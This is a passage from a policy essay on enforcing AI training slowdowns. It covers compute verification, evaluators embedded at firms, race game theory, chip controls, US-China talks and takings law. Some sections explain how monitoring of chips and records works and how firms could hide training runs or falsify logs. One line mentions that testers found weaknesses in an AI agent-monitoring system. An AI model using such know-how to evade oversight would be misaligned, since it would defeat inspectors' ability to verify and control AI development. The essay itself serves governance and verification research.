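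Firms can lawfully jointly ask the government for a limit, and each can then obey it without making an agreement with the others. An implementing law that set the waiting period or the cap would therefore avoid most of the competition-law problem. Congress could also protect a supervised agreement, as the Defense Production Act does by giving companies a defence against competition claims when they follow a voluntary plan the government has approved.

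Such protection needs limits, because firms that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices. Officials should attend the meetings. The exemption should cover only the slowdown and end on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Even with these limits, customers may pay more while the exemption lasts.

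## How can inspectors check an AI firm without exposing its secrets?

Whether Congress imposed a slowdown or the firms adopted one themselves, someone would have to check that every firm complied. But the best evidence of Larkfield's compliance is also the information its rivals would most like to see.

### What the firm hides and what the inspector needs

Larkfield's most valuable secret is the model's parameters, or weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. The firm's training methods come next, because a rival that learned how to get the same results with half the computing power could halve the cost of every later training run. Customers also send the firm private material, such as patients' notes or a bank's software, and a leak would harm them as well as Larkfield. The firm's plans lose their value within months, but a rival could use them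 to time its own launch.

An inspector enforcing a limit on training needs to know how much computing power Larkfield used, what the firm used it for, and what the resulting model can do. The inspector can learn all this without taking away a copy of the weights or reading customers' messages. The amount of computing power is the easiest to check because the inspector can estimate it without seeing any software. Someone has to run the model to learn what it can do.

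*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a firm declares and checking that it has left nothing out. Larkfield could report its March run truthfully but omit another, so inspectors would have to account for all its chips, including those supposedly used only to serve customers.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Is it ready? |
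|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and site visits | Where the declared chips are | The size and layout of data centres | Yes, if governments grant access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That those chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Almost nothing about the software | Nearly, with minor changes to existing technology |
| Records of computing use, with sample checks | What the declared chips did | Code and data, unless trusted computers keep them private | No |
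| Power meters and network taps | Whether the records match the chips' activity | Electricity use, or the data passing between chips | No |
| Security features in chips | Which program or model ran | Only results that both sides agreed to release | Basic versions exist |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | Whatever staff may discuss | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | How the firm trains, tests and uses its models | A great deal, but to few people | In use at Anthropic |

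In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but they think governments could still check many agreements soon by letting inspectors into data centres. A firm that wants to keep inspectors out therefore has a good reason to help pay for that research.

### Counting the chips

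Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, while developers can increasingly split one training run across several data centres. Inspectors might therefore have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips.

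Future chips could let inspectors check their location remotely. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message within four milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Measurements from several places would narrow down its position without revealing what it was doing. But the chip would have to be very hard to tamper with, which probably requires better security than existing chips have.

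Inspectors can also restrict how chips work together. In one design, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough for answering customers' questions in text, but not for the chips to contribute much to a large training run. Larkfield could put the 60,000 chips it isn't using for training behind such connections, so that inspectors could concentrate on the other 40,000. The firm would keep its code private, but it would give up some innovation freedom because it couldn't quickly switch those 60,000 chips to a new research project.

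Some companies could gain from this kind of monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the US government could check how foreign buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American firms could sell more.

### Checking what the chips did

To find out how Larkfield used its chips, inspectors can ask for a record of each chip's work, much as nuclear inspectors ask for a record of plutonium:

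unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours

Over 90 days, Larkfield's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^25 operations, with the chips running at 40 per cent of top speed, would use about 7 million of those, or about 3 per cent. To rule out a secret run of that size, inspectors would have to verify about 97 per cent of the chip-hours. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, they would have to verify 99.7 per cent. A stricter limit is therefore harder to check and would require Larkfield to open more of its records.

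Larkfield could also write false records. Inspectors could test the records by repeating a random sample of the work on other computers. Suppose the firm divides its records into 10,000 equal pieces and 1 per cent are false. Checking 300 pieces at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false piece. If Larkfield disguised its entire planned run, which would take up 39 per cent of its chip-hours, six checks would give them about the same chance.

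This assumes that repeating a false piece always exposes it. Computers don't always get identical results when they repeat an AI calculation, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept. Baker and colleagues list better tests for false records among the research problems. Inspectors would also need the code and data to repeat the work. To protect the code and data, both sides would need a computer centre that neither could secretly control, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

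Power meters reveal much less. A chip in heavy use draws more electricity than an idle one, so a meter can show whether the recorded amount of work is plausible. A network tap, a device that reads the data passing between chips, gives stronger evidence because the data can be compared with the work Larkfield declared. That data includes the firm's most sensitive information, so the tap would have to analyse it internally and release only the result. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need the hardware around the chips to be redesigned.

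### Hardware that hides the content

Some chips already have a sealed area that protects a program and its data from the computer's owner. Larkfield and an inspector could use such a chip to test the finished model without showing each other their secrets.

Larkfield would load the weights and the inspector would load the test questions. The chip would run only code that both had approved. It would then release the score and a fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights but can't be used to reconstruct them. The chip would sign both with a secret key stored inside it. Once the model was on sale, a second chip could produce the fingerprint of the version customers were using. If the fingerprints matched, the inspector would know that Larkfield was selling the tested model. The inspector wouldn't see the weights, and Larkfield wouldn't see the questions,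 so it couldn't train its next model on them.

Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They thought engineers could design and test one alternative in less than two years. It would attach a secure processor to an existing AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still described many such technologies as unbuilt or insufficiently tested. AI has become much better at engineering since then, which may shorten the remaining work.

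Even perfect hardware would prove only that a particular model got a particular score, not that the test was any good.

Secure hardware also carries a political risk. A device that checks what a chip is doing could also be built to switch the chip off, and Anthropic's experience in June shows why a firm might fear that. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. They would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, exempting most companies and university laboratories.

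### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent. If ten know, it is 18 per cent.

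Staff could also reveal trade secrets unrelated to compliance. A programme can reduce this risk by limiting the subjects staff may report on and keeping their reports confidential. Interviewers might want to use lie detectors, but governments could abuse any that worked well.

National intelligence agencies can investigate without the other country's permission, but they may have to expose a source to convince anyone else.

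Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" for detecting violations: chip security features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it once in 64 times. The last three, which rely mostly on people, would all miss it once in eight. In practice the failures are related, because a government that frightens potential whistleblowers also makes honest interviews less likely.

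### How embedded evaluators work at Anthropic

Inspectors can't use chip records to verify compliance with most of a firm's internal rules. If Larkfield promised to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one, someone inside the firm would have to check which model its engineers were using. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in firms the key step in verifying any commitment to pace AI development.

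Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gives the team's six members equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

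*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but that Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR may then disclose that Anthropic removed information and whether it was important to METR's findings. These terms are clearly better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have blocked entirely, though it neither did so nor removed anything.

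The new terms got their first serious test on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic's redactions, "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

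Secrecy was less of a problem in an earlier trial, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the firms withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The November assessment covered a more commercially sensitive subject, because a rival could copy whatever made Anthropic's research faster. That is also the subject on which a pacing rule most needs evidence.

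In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra says AI firms' claims about losing control of their models are still too vague to verify cleanly, so evaluators should investigate like scientists and show their evidence. Other firms could then learn from it, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Where publication would reveal too much, a government agency or a second evaluator could read the full version in confidence. This would at least test METR's reasoning, though the public still couldn't check it.

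### Could an inspector leak the secrets?

Anyone with access could leak a firm's secrets, and attackers can target the inspector's own organisation. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

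The best precaution is to keep the secrets inside the firm. If evaluators work on the firm's computers in its offices, an attacker who breaks into the evaluator's own network should find much less. Chemical inspectors similarly analyse samples at the plant. A rival could already bribe some of Anthropic's thousands of employees, and six evaluators would add few more targets.

This is less reassuring if the inspector works for a rival government, which may want the secrets itself. Sealed hardware would help most in that case, because the inspector would see only the agreed result. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both countries could evaluate a model and report only the result. Each country would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with that system, which may be as hard as checking the original model.

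### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It told the press that it had about 35 employees, which Gyges considers far too few to monitor a company of Anthropic's size. Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

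METR's funding is less of a problem than it first appears, although it isn't completely separate from the companies METR assesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which Gyges points out would cost a great deal to buy. METR doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a charitable funder whose main donors invest in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the funder meant the money for METR.

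METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has also scrutinised other firms. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

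This is good evidence that METR will disagree with a firm that gives it access, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about dismissal. A law could address it by guaranteeing access and letting a regulator choose the evaluators. The evaluators would also need more staff. Financial auditors don't check every transaction, but six people can examine only a small part of what a frontier AI firm does, so it matters that they, not the firm, choose which part.

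### Won't states hide more than firms do?

Unlike a company, a government can keep a project secret by classifying the work, punishing anyone who talks and refusing entry to its military sites. Baker and colleagues designed their system with a state determined to hide its work in mind, as did Scher and Thiergart, but neither team claims that the technical methods are ready to catch one.

A state that refuses an inspection still gives something away, because a treaty can treat refusal as a violation in itself. Inspectors also don't have to be certain of catching a cheat. Take the earlier invented race between the United States and China, with 100 for winning, 60 each for joint restraint and a loss of 1,000 each in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, a country that secretly races while the other holds back can expect 78. If the other finds out and races too, with an even chance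 of winning, the cheat can expect only 29. With a probability q of discovery, restraint is the better choice when

78 × (1 − q) + 29 × q < 60

This is true once q is above about 37 per cent, so an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed more violations than they caught. But they would have to discover the cheating early enough for the other country to catch up, and an AI project can move quickly.

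False alarms also do harm. If one country wrongly concluded that the other was cheating and started to race, both would go from an outcome worth 60 to one worth 29. Inspectors with ambiguous evidence should therefore be able to ask for more access before any government makes an accusation. An honest firm would then have good reason to show them more than the treaty requires.

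## What happens if some countries or firms stay outside?

Inspectors can only work in countries that let them in. A state that hasn't joined a treaty, called a non-party, isn't bound by it, so a firm there can keep training while firms in member states wait for permission. A company like Larkfield may worry more about a rival that escapes the limit than about the limit itself.

### A game with two firms

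Suppose Larkfield and a rival, Quillon, must each choose whether to hold back or race. Each firm's profit, in billions of dollars, depends on both choices.

| | Quillon holds back | Quillon races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield holds back | 10 each | Larkfield 4, Quillon 12 |
| Larkfield races | Larkfield 12, Quillon 4 | 6 each |

Two hypothetical AI firms, Larkfield and Quillon, must each choose whether to race or hold back. Larkfield earns 2 more by racing, whatever Quillon does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if Quillon holds back, and 6 instead of 4 if Quillon races. Quillon faces the same choice, so both race and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A chief executive in this position can sincerely ask for a limit on the whole industry and still refuse to adopt it alone.

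A penalty can change the choice. If inspectors catch a racing firm with probability p, the penalty F must satisfy

p × F > 2

To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed $4 billion if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, or $20 billion if it is 10 per cent. The July FRONTIER text sets a fine of $10 million a day for breaking a suspension order, which would take 400 days to reach $4 billion.

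If Quillon is based in a country that hasn't joined the treaty, everybody may know that it is racing, but no member can fine it. Larkfield then earns 4 by obeying the treaty and would earn 6 by ignoring it.

### What the game leaves out

The profits in the table ignore the chance that racing causes a disaster. Suppose each firm that races adds three percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each firm 100. Racing then brings in 2 but costs the racing firm an expected 3, so both firms would hold back even without a treaty. If each adds only one percentage point, that expected cost falls to 1 and both still race, because neither counts the harm to its rival or the public.

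Firms also face this choice more than once. If Quillon would respond to one year of racing by Larkfield by racing every year afterwards, Larkfield would gain 2 once and lose 4 in each later year. It should hold back as long as a dollar next year is worth at least a third of a dollar today, which it nearly always is. But this threat works only if Quillon notices the cheating and there is a next round. A firm that expects AI to build better AI may think that one good year would give it a permanent lead, in which case threats about later years would do little to deter it.

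The third omission is that governments take sides. If a government gave its firm a subsidy of 3 for racing, the firm's gain would rise from 2 to 5, and the penalty needed at even odds would rise from 4 to 10. A government that wants its firm to win might not collect the penalty. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

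### Do firms leave?

Larkfield could also move to a country without limits, though AI firms have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then in draft. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested.

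Firms more often keep a product out of one market than relocate. Meta withheld Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but apparently to make American investment and technology easier to obtain, not to escape safety rules.

No frontier AI firm appears to have moved its headquarters because of a safety rule. This is weak evidence about how firms would respond to a strict treaty, since no safety rule has yet stopped a frontier training run. A firm facing MIRI's ban would have far more reason to leave than one that had to publish a safety report. To move, it would need a new supply of electricity, staff willing to relocate, and permission to take its chips abroad. Larkfield's 100,000 chips cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and American export rules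 already restrict where it can send them.

### Starting together

A treaty can be written to take effect only after its most important members have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. An AI treaty could base its threshold on computing power instead. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, so any threshold above 85 per cent would require both countries to ratify.

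If the treaty took effect for all parties at the same time, Larkfield would avoid holding back alone and earning 4. The parties would still be tempted to cheat later, so the treaty would still need inspections and penalties.

If an AI treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China ratified it, either government could delay it forever. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states before it takes effect, including the United States and China, which have both signed but not ratified it. For AI, narrow rules could start early among willing countries, while more burdensome ones, such as a cap on training, could wait until both powers ratify.

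### Chips as leverage

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms can rent computing power abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November. The rule aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose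 headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

The test for remote access depends on who owns the customer, regardless of where the data centre is. A treaty could use a similar test so that Larkfield couldn't escape a limit by training its model in a country that hasn't joined.

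Chip controls encourage restraint only if a country can escape them by holding back. Suppose Quillon is Chinese, Larkfield holds back, and losing American chips lowers Quillon's payoff by 3. If Quillon loses the chips whatever it does, its payoff is 9 from racing and 7 from holding back, so racing is still better by 2. If it loses them only when it races, its payoff is 9 from racing and 10 from holding back, so holding back is better by 1.

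The present controls are much closer to the first kind. They slow Chinese firms, which protects American firms, but Washington has not offered to relax them in return for restraint. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the United States kept chip controls out of the September talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by Castillo and Chan, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington also restricts China's access to computing power, a fair question that American officials haven't answered.

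China also has leverage. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs. The United States was still trying to restore supplies in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). American leverage will also shrink as China learns to make better chips.

### Certifying countries

Access to customers is another source of pressure on outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms or models. Members would stop importing products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

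To earn a certificate, a country might have to license large training runs, the firms that carry them out, and big data centres. As examples, Trager and colleagues suggest covering runs above 10^24 operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre couldn't provide computing power to an unlicensed firm, and would have to account for every chip it bought. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could fail certification either because its rules were too lax or because it didn't enforce them.

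Under the plan, countries could lose their own certificates if they kept trading with uncertified ones. Punishing an outsider normally takes political effort, and each country would rather leave it to the others. This rule would make punishment the default, so a country would have to make an effort to keep trading with the outsider. But Trager and colleagues admit that if a key market left, others might follow.

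Careful firms in an uncertified country would lose their foreign customers, just as careless ones would. That would give the careful firms a reason to press their government for better regulation, as Thai airlines had after 2015.

The game gives a rough idea of how large the club must be. Suppose Quillon's country stays out, and Quillon loses its sales to members, which are a share m of its total. If Larkfield held back, Quillon would earn 12 × (1 − m) by racing. When m is above one-sixth, that is less than the 10 it would earn by holding back too. If Larkfield raced, Quillon would earn 6 × (1 − m) by racing, which is less than the 4 it would earn by holding back when m is above one-third. So if members bought more than a third of Quillon's output, Quillon would do better in a country that joined, even if it had to hold back.

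Europe and Japan might have that much influence over American firms, which sell worldwide, but they probably have less over Chinese firms, which rely more on customers at home. Foreign users can also download a Chinese open-weight model, which leaves customs officers no shipment to stop. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Members would also have to agree on which models the rules cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all twenty regulate the same four functions but differ on nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models by one of their properties and also set a numerical threshold. A common certificate would therefore require most of the others to change their rules, though probably not their aims.

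Under this plan, national regulators would deal with the firms directly, which should help firms keep their secrets from foreign governments. As with the conditional pause, the United States and China would have to trust each other's regulators. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could continue its work.

### Rewards and smaller clubs

Members can also reward countries for joining. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology, while Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure. A country that openly stays out is certain to miss the reward, so in the game a reward worth slightly more than 2 to its firm would be enough to persuade it to join. To deter a secret cheat with an even chance of being caught, the potential loss must be more than 4.

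Rewards cost more than penalties, because members must pay them every year, whereas a penalty that deters everyone rarely has to be used. AI firms would probably pay part of the cost. Larkfield could easily afford to set aside 2 per cent of its chips, worth about $62 million, for poorer members. The harder problem is that sharing AI also spreads its dangers, so members would have to choose carefully what to share.

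Governments seem to care a lot about such benefits. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Geneva dialogue in July, and that governments were the only group to rank building national AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. But Chinese firms already publish capable models that anyone can download, and a government that can get those without conditions has less reason to accept a treaty's limits in exchange for access to AI.

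Countries that don't want to wait for the United States and China could form a club without them. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group while wider talks continue, partly because a working alternative may help the wider group agree. The countries that signed the September call for control of frontier AI might be willing founders, but few of the largest training runs would take place on their territory. They would have to rely on their importance as customers and suppliers to the chip industry. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

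China and the United States already lead clubs of their own. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica. Neither club limits what an AI firm may train. However, Pax Silica plans to test a system at Panama's ports that records where chip shipments come from. The system is meant to speed up trade, but a treaty could adapt it to keep count of chips.

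Even a coalition led by the United States and China would need more members. Scher and colleagues expect that without wider enforcement, a developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. They propose sanctions if rewards don't persuade the remaining countries to join.

| Remedy | What it asks of American firms | What it asks of Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint entry into force | Accept the limit once China has joined | Accept the limit once the United States has joined |
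| Conditional chip controls | Give up sales to countries that stay out | Hold back, or lose American chips |
| Certification | Obtain licences at home, or lose customers in member countries | The same, and perhaps lose access to chips too |
| Shared benefits | Provide some computing power or technology | The same, and stop giving non-parties equal access |
| A club without either power | Follow the club's rules to sell there | The same, though free downloads are hard to stop |

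### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China say they want to work together on AI risks, but they have announced no joint limit on frontier models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. They agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents and on further talks in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

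Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader plans on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would not require any firm to delay a model, but it could eventually make certification easier, since regulators who use similar tests can more readily accept each other's results.

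Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not let anyone stifle it.

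Reports differ on what Trump opposed. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", while according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, he rejected "robust regulation". Only the first version would leave room for strict American rules, but either would rule out an international licence for Larkfield while the policy lasts.

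BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two presidents agreed on basic safety measures. This needs confirmation, because EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remain.

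Stanford University's AI100 project finds in its November report that international talks on AI safety have brought no progress, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The project also criticises both countries for treating AI as a contest they must win, and concludes that effective rules are possible only if the two cooperate.

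### Would limits hand the lead to China?

The effect depends on which limit the treaty sets. Brookings estimates that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind American ones, although Castillo and Chan report that some match American models by certain measures and often cost less to use. If the lead is six months, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for American firms alone would use up about two months of it, by the AI Futures Project's estimate. A pause of several years would use up all of it. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would have almost no effect on the lead, because no firm's lead depends on providing such help.

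McBride and Thierer's warning that China would sign a treaty and cheat is therefore strongest against long, burdensome limits that inspectors can't check, and much weaker against short or narrow ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, and their argument has some official support. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless.

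Some evidence suggests that China shares an interest in limits. Besides Xi's remarks, the head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the dangers. Since 2023, Chinese firms have had to submit many public chatbots to a security assessment and register them with the government. Those rules mostly concern political content, but they show that Beijing is willing to make its AI firms ask permission.

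This doesn't prove that China would accept a cap on training. As the country in second place, China has an obvious reason to welcome a slowdown by the leader, and Xi also told the Shenzhen meeting that AI was an engine of growth. Chinese officials are also suspicious of American motives. When Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering" and said AI should develop for the good of all, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

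The United States hasn't offered China a joint limit with something in return, so China has never had to choose whether to accept one. American negotiators could offer computing power in exchange for restraint that inspectors could verify. Selling the chips outright would be risky, since China could leave the treaty and keep them. Renting Chinese firms time on chips in monitored data centres outside China would be safer, because the United States could cut off access the day China broke the agreement. The November rule restricts this kind of access, so the United States could offer to relax it.

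## What legal rights does a firm have when a treaty cuts into its business?

Governments would make such a deal, but companies like Larkfield would bear much of its cost. Larkfield couldn't sue over the treaty itself, but it could claim compensation for damage done by the implementing law in two main ways. Many constitutions protect private property from the state. States have also signed more than 2,000 investment treaties, in which they promise to treat each other's investors fairly and usually let those investors take complaints to arbitrators. Both routes normally leave the law in place and mainly determine whether the firm or the taxpayer pays for the damage.

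As an American company, Larkfield could sue the US government under the Constitution, but it could bring a claim under an investment treaty only against a foreign state where it had invested. The United States has no investment treaty with China or with the EU as a whole. The US trade agreement with Singapore allows investment claims, so a Singaporean shareholder in Larkfield might be able to bring one against the United States.

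### The American test for a taking

The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Seizing a building is clearly a taking. A rule that leaves the owner in possession but destroys much of the property's value can also count as one, called a regulatory taking.

The leading case is *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, which would have brought in at least $3 million a year in rent. The city refused because the station was a protected landmark. By six votes to three, the US Supreme Court ruled that the city owed nothing. It considered three factors:

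- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had based an investment
- what kind of action the government took, since seizing property is harder to justify than regulating it

The Court considered the whole property, not just the airspace. Penn Central could still run the station at a reasonable profit and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites. In a dissent quoted in Princeton University's edited version of the case, Justice Rehnquist asked whether all taxpayers should share the cost of preserving landmarks.

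Suppose a new law caps training at 10^25 operations, and Larkfield's value falls by a third, from $1,000 billion to $667 billion. American courts have refused compensation for proportionally much larger losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a ban on brickmaking in part of Los Angeles cut the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, and the owner got nothing. Most of Larkfield's loss is profit it hoped to make from models it hasn't built, which the Constitution doesn't generally protect. The firm's chips are property, but it can still use them to serve customers.

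Larkfield has a better argument about expectations, because it bought its chips when no law limited training, but it would probably still lose. AI companies have discussed licensing in public since 2023, so a limit would hardly be a surprise. The cap would also apply to every firm and be intended to prevent harm.

A temporary pause would be even easier to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

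The government would have a weaker case if it demanded a copy of Larkfield's weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop was a taking, even though the growers could keep the rest. Inspections are legally safer for the government, because the Court said in 2021 that health and safety inspections required for a permit will generally not be takings.

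### Monsanto's trade secrets

*Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) is the case most like AI licensing, because it concerned secrets that a company had given to a regulator. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it submitted. A 1978 law let the EPA use one company's studies when assessing a rival's product, provided the rival offered to pay. The law also let the EPA publish some of the data.

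The US Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on when the company had submitted each study.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Was sharing the data a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for trade secrets | Possibly |
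| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for some data, then sharing for a payment | No |

Monsanto had submitted the last group of studies knowing the terms, in exchange for permission to sell its products. It won no money at that stage even for the middle group, because an arbitrator could still set a fair price for the data. If Monsanto received that price, it would have no further claim against the government.

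Larkfield should therefore have few claims against a licensing law that states from the start who will see its evidence, though a law that promised secrecy and later withdrew it would invite a claim. The Court's reasoning is a little generous to the government, since a company that must hand over its secrets or leave the market isn't choosing very freely. In the raisin case, the Court declined to extend that reasoning to ordinary food, pointing out that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A frontier model would probably be closer to a dangerous pesticide than to ordinary food.

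### Philip Morris in Uruguay

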